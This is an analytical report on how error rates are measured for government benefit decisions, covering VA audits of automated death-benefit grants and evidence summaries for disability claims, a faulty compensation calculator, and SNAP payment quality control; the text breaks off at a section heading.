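Early testing had suggested that the software made more mistakes when hypertension (high blood pressure) had caused or contributed to the death. Only about 1,000 of the grants involved such deaths, so a simple random sample of 160 would have included about 19 of them, too few to test this. The auditors therefore sampled 80 hypertension cases and 80 others, then weighted the results to match the caseload. Judging from the published totals, each hypertension case represented about 12 decisions and each of the others about 89.

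Nine of the 160 decisions led to a wrong payment. After weighting, the best estimate was 418 wrong payments in the year, or about 5% of grants, with a 90% range of 124 to 713. The money involved was about $6.7 million, with a range of $1.6 million to $11.8 million. The body of the VA OIG report gives lower limits of 2% of decisions and $2.7 million. These limits are cautious, but readers can easily mistake them for estimates. The total also includes underpayments, although news reports described it as overpayments.

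VBA objected that the report didn't explain how VA OIG had determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error, or how the two groups compared. VA OIG replied that it had made no such finding and had used the larger sample to test an early suspicion. VA OIG had also shared its method with VBA's head of quality sampling at the start, and VBA had raised no concerns until its formal comments.

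The published figures allow the comparison that VBA wanted. Only one way of dividing the nine errors between the groups produces the audit's estimate:

5 × 12.4 + 4 × 89.1 ≈ 418

Five of the 80 hypertension cases had payment errors, as did four of the 80 others. These rates, 6% and 5%, are too close to support the early suspicion. VA OIG's reply was therefore accurate, though publishing the two rates would have settled the argument. The design also made the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of 294 decisions compared with about 230 for a simple random sample of 160.

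As in Philadelphia, the auditors did not draw a matching sample of claims decided by staff, so the audit can't show whether the software does better than the officials it replaces.

### Right results with the reasons missing

VA OIG used the same payment error and procedural deficiency classes as in the Philadelphia audit, but counted legal errors instead of potential impact errors. Legal errors were violations of law or regulations, whether or not they affected the family's entitlement.

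| Fault | Class | Sampled decisions, out of 160 | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | Monetary impact | 9 | 418 |
| Incomplete evidence list in the decision | Legal and procedural | 160 | 8,119 |
| No favourable findings in the letter | Legal | 145 | 7,166 |
| Evidence list in the letter lacked required details | Procedural | 145 | 7,166 |
| No long explanation of the decision | Procedural | 159 | 8,107 |
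| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | Procedural | 134 | 6,493 |

In one of the payment cases, the department had already accepted a veteran's hypertension as service-connected, but the death certificate gave the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, a different condition involving high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Nieberg reports that the software still granted the claim, approving $22,692 two days after the family applied. An official would have needed a medical opinion to connect the two conditions. Other payment errors included wrong start dates, failure to verify eligibility, and failure to pay extra to surviving spouses who needed a carer.

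The legal errors concern the summary of evidence and the list of favourable findings that federal law requires the department to give a family. Favourable findings are facts the department has decided in the claimant's favour, such as that the death was service-connected. Most of the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, even though the software may have used other documents, such as proof that the claimant was the surviving spouse. The letters had a section called "Findings of Facts", but it typically referred the reader to a generic attachment about the legal criteria.

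Even after a family wins its claim, a missing list of favourable findings matters if the department looks at the claim again, because those findings bind later decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer whom WHQR interviewed, warned that the department may try to withdraw benefits it granted by mistake, and that families have only a limited time to request a hearing.

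The procedural faults varied more in seriousness. Letters described evidence as "The application" or "Proof of the Veteran's death", without the form numbers and dates of receipt that the manual requires. The date of receipt can affect when payments should start. Entries on the summary sheet, an internal document, were in the wrong order. VA OIG itself found the manual unclear about whether the sheet should include the disability entries.

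All 160 decisions in the sample failed the evidence requirement. By the rule of three, there could still have been up to about 150 compliant decisions in the year, which is roughly consistent with the auditors' lower limit of 7,969 faulty ones. The headline of WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) goes too far, because the available evidence supported most of the grants. The audits also do not show that the software was worse than the Philadelphia official, whose estimated error rate was 84%, because they defined errors differently.

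The auditors reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar faults. The sample was too small to give a precise error rate, but because software repeats its errors, it was enough to show that the problem persisted. VA OIG did not recommend that VBA search the audited year for other wrong payments or send corrected letters to the families.

### A checklist for the result

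VBA's quality reviewers used one checklist for claims that staff decided and another for automated claims. The audit describes the main differences:

| What reviewers checked | Staff decisions | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and research of evidence | Yes | No |
| Complete summary of the evidence | Yes | No |
| Correctness of the grant | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy of the data taken from documents | Not a separate item | Yes |
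| Compliance with the automation rules | Not applicable | Yes |

A reviewer following the automated checklist would pass a correct grant even if its letter listed only "Proof of the Veteran's death", because the software had read the certificate accurately and followed its rules. Reviewing more cases would not change this.

The emphasis on outcomes is part of the problem because it leaves out procedural errors. The checklist also treated the software's own rules as the standard, so a letter that omitted favourable findings met the standard if the rules didn't tell the software to list them. Citron raised this concern about testing code against its specification, and here the system was already sending letters to thousands of families.

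VBA also reviewed the software after upgrades and when it noticed trends. During the audited year, neither kind of review led to a recommendation for improving the software.

VBA accepted the recommendation to revise the checklist but insisted that it would never match the one for staff. It argued that staff checklists look for "human variance that does not exist in the requirements-based automation environment." This is partly right, because if every letter comes from the same template, nobody needs to read 8,000 letters to learn that the template lacks a section. But each version of the template then needs one thorough check against the law, which VBA's checklist left out. Some variation also remains, because death certificates differ in wording and the software has to interpret them, as the pulmonary hypertension case shows. VA OIG replied that it wanted equal scrutiny rather than identical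 checklists, and closed this recommendation in July 2026.

### A defect reported in April 2020

As early as April 2020, a VBA analyst reported in the department's software defect tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The Pension and Fiduciary Service took no action. It reasoned that the decision would list the certificate and the letter would list the application, so the two together would satisfy the law. VBA closed the report the same month.

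Staff told the auditors that VBA began phasing in the automation in May 2020, but VBA's formal comments give November 2019 as the start for this type of claim. On either date, the analyst had found the fault before the software's first decisions or within a few months of them. The auditors found the same fault in decisions from 2023 and 2024, and similar ones in late 2025.

VBA already knew what the decisions looked like, so more sampling wouldn't have helped. The disagreement was over whether they showed a defect, and the office that settled it had also written the rules. That office later reviewed automated decisions with its own checklist, which didn't cover the disputed issue. A defect log is useful only if someone outside the office that owns the software can question a decision to close an entry. At a minimum, a legal objection should go to a lawyer before anyone marks it resolved.

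### Changing the rule after failing it

VA OIG briefed VBA on its early findings in March 2025. That same month, VA removed from its manual the rule that software and staff must include a long explanation in survivor decisions. Of the 160 sampled decisions, 159 had broken that rule. After the change, the same wording would no longer count as an error, but the explanations families received would be no clearer.

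There is a reasonable case for the change. The department had made the rule itself and could change it without Congress. Staff told the auditors that claims processors in the field often wrote short explanations too, which suggests that the rule no longer described normal practice. VA OIG agreed that a short explanation may be enough in many cases. A widow whose husband died of a condition the department had accepted years earlier probably doesn't need several paragraphs on why his death certificate was persuasive. The change also applied to both staff and software, so they still had to meet the same standard.

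The manual still requires extra text when a decision needs it, for example when the evidence on both sides is equally persuasive and the family therefore wins. Unlike a claims processor, the software can't recognise such a case. Changing a standard is legitimate when the old rule served no purpose in the cases now exempted and the agency can identify the others. VBA could have the software send any claim with conflicting evidence to staff, but the audit describes no such safeguard. The change came in the same month as the briefing, so it looks more like a response to the finding than to the needs of families.

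The auditors judged each decision by the rule in force when the software made it, which prevents an agency from erasing old errors by editing its manual. But comparing error rates across years requires applying the same rule to every year. An evaluator who applied the old rule to 2024 and the new one to 2026 could report that faulty explanations had fallen from 99% to almost nothing, even if the software had produced identical text in both years.

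VBA couldn't remove the requirements for evidence summaries and favourable findings in this way, because they come from federal law. In its formal comments of March 2026, it said instead that the automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". Its own Pension and Fiduciary staff had agreed a year earlier with the findings on evidence, and in May 2025 with those on favourable findings. VBA argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and doesn't specify whether they belong in the decision or the letter. The second point has some merit, but VA OIG accepted the details in either document and still found them missing from most decisions.

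Despite this dispute, VBA promised to fix the text. It planned to move the automation to a new platform in April 2026, then improve the explanations, evidence dates and favourable findings by the end of October. In August, VA OIG still listed its recommendation to correct the automation as open, a month after closing the one about the checklist.

### What Congress heard about end-to-end automation

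The PACT Act of 2022 expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. Section 701(b) required VA to send Congress a five-year plan for modernising VBA's computer systems. The plan had to describe how VA would incorporate a list of principles. Under these principles, automation should make decisions faster and more accurate without weakening claimants' rights to due process or the department's duty to notify them. It "should not be end-to-end or lack intermediation", and employees should continue to make the decisions on approving claims and granting benefits. VBA had already automated those decisions for death benefits.

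On 3 August 2022, a week before the Act became law, VA's lawyers advised that the word "should" made these principles aspirational rather than binding. In their view, the section required VA only to describe how it intended to incorporate the principles, and did not prevent it from paying certain survivor benefits automatically. The bill's history gives this reading some support. A House bill on the same subject, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), expressed support for automation as a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force. VBA had also been granting another category of death benefit automatically since 2014, through a process that Congress later wrote into law.

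Even under the lawyers' interpretation, VA had to describe what it was doing. VA's *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (2023) has an appendix that lists each principle beside the sections that address it. The sections listed for the principle against end-to-end automation are mostly about tools that help staff. In one, software proposes a decision and "The claims processor then reviews the information." Another begins, "Employees decide the outcome of a claim". The plan lists the death-benefit software as "Pension Automation" in a long table of systems, with a schedule for upgrading it.

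In the plan, VA was willing to tell Congress about some automatic payments to survivors, the more than 19,700 burial payments it made in fiscal year 2021 within a day of learning of a veteran's death. But VA OIG found that neither the plan nor its 2024 supplement disclosed that software granted some death-benefit claims with no human involvement. In June 2023, Tellez (2023) told Congress on VA's behalf that "embracing automated decision support tools" was a key principle of section 701(b). That phrase is close to the plan's first principle, but it omits the limits in the law.

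The department's acting deputy chief information officer told a House hearing in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Even if accurate, this statement could give the wrong impression of how the department decides death-benefit claims, which belong to a separate programme.

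VA OIG recommended that VBA consult the department's lawyers about whether the plan complied with the law and correct it if necessary, but did not find that VA had broken the law. It closed the recommendation in July 2026. Whatever the legal answer, the omission matters for evaluation because lawmakers who believe that an official approves every claim have no reason to ask what the software's error rate is or whether its checklist covers the letters.

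### A calculator whose faults nobody could date

Some veterans with severe disabilities, such as blindness or the loss of two limbs, receive special monthly compensation on top of or in place of the ordinary rates. The rules are difficult, so VBA requires claims processors to use a calculator and file a copy of the result. The calculator had two versions, both decision-support tools. One had been on an internal website since 2011, and the other, with a first documented release in 2017, was part of the software that staff use to write decisions.

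In November 2023, someone alleged that the built-in calculator gave wrong answers. VA OIG's *VBA’s Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) tested it on the combinations of disabilities named in the allegation and others the auditors chose, then compared the results with the law and with the older calculator. The older calculator was right every time. The built-in one made errors that would underpay veterans by $133 to $4,171 a month, and one that would overpay them by $373. It found no entitlement for a veteran who was nearly blind in one eye and could perceive only light with the other, which would underpay that veteran by $1,153.65 a month. For a veteran who had lost the use of both feet and one hand, it gave only an error message.

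The auditors had chosen the test cases, so VA OIG said its results did not represent the calculator's overall accuracy. It also could not tell how many veterans the faults had affected, because officials might have noticed a wrong answer or used the older calculator, and most of the awards needed a second signature. The auditors could not see which calculator an official had used without opening the individual file.

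They also couldn't establish when the faults began, because VBA had converted the calculator's rules to a new version in 2023 and the old version was no longer available for comparison. The faults might have begun with the conversion or existed since 2017. At 2023 rates, the nearly blind veteran in the example would have lost about $14,000 over one year or $97,000 over seven.

VBA could have answered most of these questions by keeping a few simple records: a copy of each version of the rules, the dates when it was in use, and the version number behind every result. Auditors could then have run the same test cases through each version, found the first version that failed, and searched for the decisions that relied on it. VBA could also have regularly run the same cases through both calculators and investigated any disagreement.

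VBA switched off the built-in calculator in October 2024 and planned to certify the corrections by the end of July 2025. As of May 2026, VA OIG had accepted the testing plan but still listed the corrections as open.

The death-benefit software needs the same kind of record. VBA has changed the software repeatedly since June 2020, but the audit gives a single error rate for the year without separating versions. If VBA discards the old rules when it moves to the new platform, it can no longer run the 2023 and 2024 claims through them to find the other families whose payments were wrong.

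## Automated evidence summaries in veterans' disability claims

Automated Decision Support prepares the evidence in a disability claim for the employee who decides it. VBA first used the tool in December 2021, on high blood pressure claims at its office in Boise, Idaho. Unlike the death-benefit software, it doesn't grant benefits. But even when a trained person signs the decision, a veteran can lose a valid claim because a summary left out a medical record or because nobody ordered an examination.

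### From medical records to a summary sheet

When a veteran claims a covered condition, the tool collects the veteran's VA medical records and service records, searches them for keywords and data, and writes a summary. It then determines whether the claim is ready to decide, and orders a medical examination if the evidence is insufficient. A rating specialist, or rater, uses the summary to help decide whether military service caused the condition and how severe it is, which determines the monthly payment. The early summaries carried a warning that the tool did not search every source, so raters had to check the others themselves.

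The law requires the department to help veterans gather evidence. If a claim reaches the rater without a needed examination, the department has made a "duty-to-assist" error, whether the software or an employee caused it.

Hogan (2026) investigated the tool for The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*. According to KSL's version of the article, the tool handled nearly 300,000 decisions in 2023 and 50,000 a month by April 2026, and the department plans to use it on 90% of claims by the end of 2027. VBA completed about 1.4 million disability claims between October 2025 and 22 March 2026, or roughly 250,000 a month, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The tool therefore handled about one claim in five, and the department's plan would more than quadruple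 that share.

### 94% accurate and 35% sent back

In April 2026 Margarita Devlin, a senior VBA official, told a House hearing that accuracy was over 94%, the highest in two years. The figure comes from a random sample of decided claims, both approvals and denials. Reviewers assess each claimed condition separately. KSL reported a 12-month rate close to 94%, below the 96% target. Many claims cover several conditions, and Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that only 83.31% of whole claims were free of error.

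Both rates can describe the same work. If each condition had an independent 94% chance of being decided correctly, a claim with three conditions would have no errors 0.94³, or 83%, of the time. Sandra Flint, who runs VBA's field operations, said at the hearing that VBA had switched to the rate per condition because it shows where the problems are. With the rate per claim, she said, "if you get one wrong, the whole thing is wrong." That is a good reason for managers to prefer the rate per condition, but a veteran with one wrongly denied condition has still received a wrong decision.

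A veteran who disagrees with a decision can ask for a higher-level review, in which a senior employee decides the claim again on the same evidence. If the reviewer finds a duty-to-assist error, the claim is sent back and VBA opens a new claim to fix it. VBA has a 125-day target for the review and another for the new claim, and reports them separately, so a veteran can wait 250 days while VBA meets both targets.

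Higher-level reviewers sent back about 23% of decisions in fiscal year 2021, just before the tool's launch, and 35% in fiscal year 2026. The number of recorded errors in gathering evidence rose every year in between. The table shows these figures from KSL alongside accuracy rates from The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, and NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*.

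| Measure | Cases it covers | Unit | Earlier figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per condition | Random sample of all claims | Condition | About 97% (spring 2022) | About 94% |
| Accuracy per claim | Random sample of all claims | Whole claim | About 79% (2024 low) | About 83% |
| Share sent back by higher-level review | Decisions that claimants challenge | Decision | About 23% (fiscal 2021) | 35% |
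| Recorded evidence errors | Decisions that claimants challenge | Error | Over 66,000 (fiscal 2021) | Over 329,000 |

The 35% and the 94% could easily both be accurate, because the 35%, like any reversal rate, covers only the decisions that claimants challenge. VBA completed 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025. It handled about 284,000 higher-level reviews that year, according to *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026). If reviewers had sent back 35%, that would have been about 99,000 decisions, or 3% of a year's claims. The department's own rate per claim implies errors in about 17% of claims, or 500,000. The comparison is rough, because reviews concern decisions from earlier months and the 3 million includes pension claims.

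The error count uses yet another unit. If 23% of the roughly 116,000 higher-level reviews in fiscal year 2021 had led to returned decisions, there would have been about 27,000, far fewer than the 66,000 recorded errors. One returned decision can evidently contain several errors, and the count may also include some that the Board of Veterans' Appeals found. A fivefold rise in errors therefore does not mean that wrongly decided claims rose fivefold.

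Both measures worsened over the whole period, with accuracy per condition falling by about three percentage points after spring 2022. The recent trends are harder to reconcile, because accuracy recovered from a low of about 90% while recorded evidence errors continued to rise. Some of this difference is due to delay, since reviews come months after decisions. Some could come from how VBA defines an error. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits for the department's inspector general, told NOTUS that VBA's quality reviewers use a limited checklist and that the inspector general's auditors find a higher error rate.

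The error rate depends on what counts as an error, as a recent audit of decisions on painful scars shows. Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026) reports that auditors estimated at least one error in 17,900 of 47,300 decisions (38%), but overpayments in only about 920 (2%). VBA replied that the seven payment errors in the sample were "only about 0.015 percent of all decisions reviewed", but it got this figure by dividing by all 47,300 decisions, when the auditors had reviewed only 130. VBA was right that most of the errors hadn't changed a payment, but the auditors' estimated rate of payment errors is more than 100 times the rate VBA gave.

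### How much the tool could explain

The department's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told The Beam, "There is no evidence to suggest the Automated Decision Support tool is causing errors." Slaven attributed the rise to the number of denials that veterans took to higher-level review, which quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

By Hennings's figures, higher-level reviews grew about 2.5-fold between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. At the 2021 rate of errors per review, that growth alone would have raised errors from 66,000 to about 162,000, roughly half the 2026 total. But it doesn't explain why the share sent back rose from 23% to 35%. If more veterans with weak cases had asked for reviews, the share should have fallen. The Beam raised this with Slaven, who did not address it.

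Devlin's testimony further weakens the department's explanation. According to The Nimitz Group's *Faster, Better, or Both?* (2026), she said that the overall appeal rate had stayed at about 11% to 13%, so veterans have not become much more inclined to challenge decisions. A better defence is that the reviewers have changed. Hennings, a former Board judge, notes that they also grant benefits outright more often than they used to, and thinks they have become more willing to disagree with the original decision. They may also have become stricter about missing evidence.

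The critics also go further than the published data, which do not separate software mistakes from human ones. A Democratic aide on the House committee said that VBA's "quality deficit" could be "directly attributed" to the tool's errors, and the veterans' lawyer John Niles said there was "no doubt" that the tool's growth was a contributing cause.

The tool's size limits how much of the rise it could have caused. Suppose that VBA used it on a fifth of the decisions that went to higher-level review, and that reviewers still sent back 23% of the rest. For the overall rate to reach 35%, the rate for decisions that used the tool would have to be

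(0.35 − 0.8 × 0.23)/0.2 = 0.83

For the tool alone to explain the increase, reviewers would have had to send back 83% of the decisions that used it, which is hard to believe. Something else must have changed as well. A smaller effect is still quite possible. If the tool raised the rate by ten points on the fifth of decisions that used it, the overall rate would rise by two points.

There are many other possible causes. VBA hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and many were still learning when the PACT Act brought in complicated claims about toxic exposure. It has since lost about 2,400 processors and brought back mandatory overtime, and Devlin told the hearing that VBA didn't track the quality of overtime work separately. Staff also make mistakes unrelated to missing evidence. VA OIG estimated that 9,900 overrides of VBA's rating software in six months of 2024 were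 unwarranted or lacked a valid justification.

Still, the tool seems to cause some errors. In a 2025 case, a Board judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. VBA had denied the veteran's asthma claim without an examination, and the judge sent it back. Employees in Chicago, Louisville and Puerto Rico told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed important evidence. AFGE, the main staff union, reports a similar problem with automated screening of private medical records. Its *Statement for the Record* (2026) lists errors including conditions the veteran never claimed and claims wrongly marked ready to rate.

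The American Legion (2025) credited automation with better output and morale at the St. Petersburg, Florida, office, which it visited in 2024. Jason Anderson, a former rater in Boise, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss" but certainly faster.

Staff complaints can't establish how often the tool does harm. They tend to make it look worse than it is, because raters who check a summary against the file notice the records it missed, but nobody notices when it includes a record that a tired rater would have overlooked. However, raters who trust the summary without checking won't find any errors to complain about.

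### The 2023 audit of high blood pressure claims

The closest look at how the tool affects decisions is VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), which covers the tool's first ten months. It examined claims from veterans who already received compensation for high blood pressure and wanted a higher rating. VBA chose this condition first because its criteria were objective. The tool had handled 183 such claims by the end of September 2022, and the auditors reviewed two random samples of 30.

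Raters decided 16 of the 60 claims (27%) wrongly. The auditors read a third of all the claims, which narrows the 95% margin of error to about nine points. They also found duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence in 28 of the 60 summaries. One summary listed a blood pressure reading from 1902, more than 50 years before the veteran was born, and presented oxygen levels as blood pressure. Another left out one of three readings from the same day. The rater appears to have relied on the other two and raised the veteran's rating without enough evidence.

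VBA told the auditors that it had improved the search and encouraged them to look at newer claims. In the second sample, 17 of 30 summaries were faulty, compared with 11 of 30 in the first. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it does not suggest improvement.

The auditors blamed most of the wrong decisions on instructions to the raters. In December 2021, a leader of the automation project had emailed staff that a single blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, although VBA's manual called for three readings at an examination. Raters said they would decide the same claim differently depending on whether it was in the project. The department's lawyers later saw little legal risk in using one reading, but a medical opinion concluded that one was not enough. VBA's national reviewers checked 35 automated claims that raters had decided on a single reading and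 found that 27 needed correcting.

This makes it harder to divide errors between software and staff. In such a case, the tool could have copied the only available reading correctly, and the rater could have followed the email exactly. The mistake came from a rule that VBA introduced along with the tool, so it would not fit well under either "software errors" or "human errors". Project leaders told the auditors that they would have to work out whether automation or raters had caused the wrong decisions.

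VBA's own quality results at first contradicted the audit. Its reviewers checked 167 of the 183 summaries and reported 100% accuracy, including for summaries that the auditors had found faulty. A contractor then took over the reviews, checked 37 summaries and found errors in all of them. A project leader suggested that the internal reviewers lacked expertise in automation. They may well have known how to judge a finished claim but not how to check a list of readings against every record it should have come from.

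VBA relied on its routine quality reviews to check the decisions themselves. These reviews covered three of the 183 claims and found no errors. With a true error rate of 27%, three random claims would all be correct about 39% of the time, so the result was almost no evidence that the decisions were accurate.

VBA reported that the project's automated claims took 25.1 days, compared with a baseline of 61.3 days for the ordinary process. But it had also given the automated claims high priority, which shortens processing time with or without software, so the figures don't show how much of the difference was due to automation.

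VBA's offices agreed in January 2023 that raters needed three readings and that the tool's programming should reflect this. Most other fixes took longer. VA OIG closed its recommendation on clear guidance in November 2024 and the one on quality checks in September 2025. In December 2025, it accepted that VBA had improved the summaries and created a fair way to compare processing times. Devlin said in April 2026 that the department updated the tool every six to eight weeks. At that pace, the tool would have gone through more than 20 updates since the audited claims, so the 27% applies to an early version used with early instructions.

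### A test that could settle the cause

Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, told Congress in July 2026 that a pilot was "critically important" to confirm that a tool works as its supplier claims and makes the employee's job easier, according to U.S. Medicine. But the claims in the Boise pilot had special priority and instructions, and nobody audited a matching set of ordinary claims. VBA could still measure the tool's effect on accuracy.

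The cheaper way to estimate the tool's effect on the error rate is to use existing records. The tool reached four offices by August 2022 and eight by that December, and it covered high blood pressure before other conditions. An analyst could measure how much the error rate changed where the tool was introduced, then subtract the change over the same months where it wasn't. In a hypothetical example, if the error rate rose from 15% to 22% with the tool and from 14% to 18% without it, the estimated effect would be 7 − 4 = 3 percentage points.

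The subtraction removes the effects of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new overtime rule, but not of changes that affected only one. Conditions covered by the PACT Act, for example, received the tool around the time of a surge in claims and a wave of new staff, so comparing them with knee injuries could make the surge's effects look like the tool's. Comparing offices is also a problem because VBA distributes claims through a national queue, and the mix in each office can change.

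Random assignment avoids these problems. When a claim for a covered condition arrived, a computer would randomly assign it to the tool or to staff, who would gather the evidence by hand. The same raters would handle both groups in the same weeks under the same quotas. A third group could receive the automated summary while staff decided whether an examination was necessary, which would separate errors in the summary from errors in judging that a claim was ready.

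Neither study should use the share of decisions sent back as its main result, because the tool might change which veterans challenge their decisions. A better method is a re-decision audit, in which independent reviewers decide a random sample of claims from each group again, applying the law and the manual in full instead of VBA's checklist. The reviewers would need files with the automated summaries removed, so that they couldn't tell which claims had used the tool.

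The audit would have to be large. The number of claims in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a rise from 17% of claims to 20%, the reviewers would need about 2,600 claims in each of two groups, or 5,200 in total, compared with 60 in the 2023 audit. The tool handles 50,000 decisions a month, so there would be enough claims, but reviewing them would take a lot of time.

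For each claim, VBA would also need to record the tool's version, whether the tool marked the claim ready, and which documents the rater opened. A reviewer who found a missing examination could then see whether the tool had marked the claim ready and whether the rater had looked any further. The version matters because a six-month trial would probably span three or four updates.

VBA can easily compare claims processed with and without the tool for only a limited time. If the tool covers 90% of claims by the end of 2027, the remaining 10% will probably be unusual, leaving few ordinary claims for comparison unless VBA withholds the tool from some.

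## Payment error rates in US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, helped about 42 million people a month buy food in fiscal year 2024. The federal government has historically paid for the benefits, while the states decide who qualifies and how much each household gets. In a standing audit, reviewers decide about 50,000 cases again each year to measure how accurate each state's payments are, whether a caseworker, a computer program or both made the original decision. Unemployment insurance has a similar audit. The Veterans Benefits Administration would have to decide thousands of claims again to learn whether its evidence tool causes errors.

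### Deciding a case again

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C*, each state draws two random samples, one of households that receive benefits (active cases) and one of households that the state has refused or cut off (negative cases). Only active cases count towards the payment error rate.

Each month, the state's quality control staff re-examine a batch of active cases. They review the file, interview the household again, collect new evidence and work out what the household should have received. A new interview can reveal a job that nobody reported, whereas the auditors of the veterans' decisions worked from files. Reviewers also record where each error arose and why. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reprints their list of causes, which includes data entry mistakes, misapplied policy and "computer programming error". The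 review therefore covers errors by both caseworkers and software, but the published rate combines them.

The rate also includes some errors that better decisions would not have prevented. The American Public Human Services Association (APHSA), which represents state agencies, points out that a case can be correct when the state approves it and contain an error later, for example if a parent starts a second job and forgets to report it.

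States have an interest in finding few errors in their own work, so the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of the cases again, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. It then uses regression, a statistical method, to combine the state and federal findings. Suppose state reviewers found an average error of $9 per household in the whole sample, and $8 in the cases that USDA rechecked. In those same cases, federal reviewers found $10. If each extra dollar in the state's findings goes with an extra dollar in the federal ones, the adjusted average is

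10 + 1 × (9 − 8) = $11

With an average benefit of $200, this raises the state's error rate from 4.5% to 5.5%. The reviewers who approved the Philadelphia official's work faced no such outside correction.

### Calculating the rate

The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits issued. Reviewers leave out errors at or below a tolerance, which was $56 a month in fiscal year 2024 and rose to $58 in 2026. If the household didn't qualify for benefits at all, an error of any size counts.

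Suppose 100 households receive $200 each, or $20,000 in total. Five of them get $150 too much, three get $100 too little, and ten get an amount that is wrong by $40. The rate is

(5 × 150 + 3 × 100)/20,000 = 5.25%

The ten $40 errors fall under the tolerance, so the error rate excludes them. If they counted, the rate would be 7.25%, and from October 2027 the difference could cost a state 5% of its benefit spending.

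The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), an advocacy group, argues that the tolerance grossly understates errors. It cites a GAO analysis of 2013 data, in which errors below the tolerance made up 38% of misspent dollars. The group also says, incorrectly, that states don't report these errors. USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) requires states to report all errors and excludes those below the tolerance only from the error rate. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2025) defends the tolerance, arguing that states would otherwise spend limited staff time on minor discrepancies instead of serious errors. Both arguments have some merit, and USDA could address much of the criticism by publishing the rate with and without the small errors.

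Changes in the tolerance also make it harder to compare years. USDA lists thresholds of $50 in 2013, $37 in 2014, $39 in 2021 and $48 in 2022. A $45 overpayment would have counted as an error from 2014 to 2021 but not in 2013 or since 2022.

Adding overpayments and underpayments together makes sense for judging accuracy, but the total isn't the government's loss. In the example, the state overpaid $750 and underpaid $300, for a net loss of $450, or 2.25%. The total can also hide a change in the kind of error. Maryland's rate fell from 13.64% in fiscal year 2024 to 13.08% in 2025, and the state presented this as progress. But WMAR's *Maryland among America's top 10 states with highest SNAP payment error rates* reports that overpayments rose from 8.85% to 10.89% while underpayments fell from 4.79% to 2.19%, so the net cost to the government more than doubled. The rate also doesn't measure fraud,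 since USDA describes the errors as largely unintentional.

The result is still an estimate from a sample. With 50,000 reviews a year across 53 jurisdictions, the average is about 940 each. In the example, errors vary between households with a standard deviation of about $36, so the 95% margin for a sample of 940 would be

1.96 × 36.3/(√940 × 200) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The 5.25% estimate would therefore have a range of 4.1% to 6.4%. Actual errors vary more in size than those in the example, which would widen this range.

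### Households missing from the rate

A household that the state wrongly refuses receives no payment, so it can't raise the payment error rate. If the state in the example had also wrongly refused 20 other households, its rate would still have been 5.25%. If it had refused the eight households whose payments were badly wrong, its rate would have been zero.

A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers households that a state has refused, suspended or cut off. It counts a case as an error if the decision was wrong, if the state broke the procedure, or if the notice to the household was late or unclear. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a national figure of 44.5% for fiscal year 2023, up from 23% in 2016. The decision was wrong in 17% of cases. Most of the remaining errors were procedural, such as notices that a household couldn't understand.

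A state can do well on payment errors and badly on errors in refusals and terminations, or the reverse. Iowa's payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 5.34%, about half the national average, according to the state's health and human services department (Iowa HHS, 2026). But USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* reports errors in 45.7% of Iowa's refusals and terminations. The figure for Massachusetts was 21.1%, but its payment errors could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year under the new law.

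People who give up are harder to count, because a denial after a missed interview may look correct on paper. Applicants must complete an interview, and in Missouri they had to reach a call centre to do it. Some rang ten or twenty times without getting through. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) report in *Due Process on Hold* that nearly half of the state's denials were procedural, because applicants hadn't completed the interview. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. A district court ruled that these failures violated the applicants' right to due process.

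The Missouri case also shows how a shortage of capacity can reduce quality. The formula that call centres commonly use to set staffing assumes that callers who hang up don't ring again. SNAP applicants have no other way to get the benefit, so they call back, and each abandoned call adds to the next day's queue. Daw and colleagues used a queueing model that includes these repeat calls and found that the standard formula recommends too few staff. None of this affects a state's payment error rate. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* tracks payment accuracy, procedural errors and timeliness as three separate goals, but only payment accuracy determines what a state will owe under the new law.

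### What states will pay from October 2027

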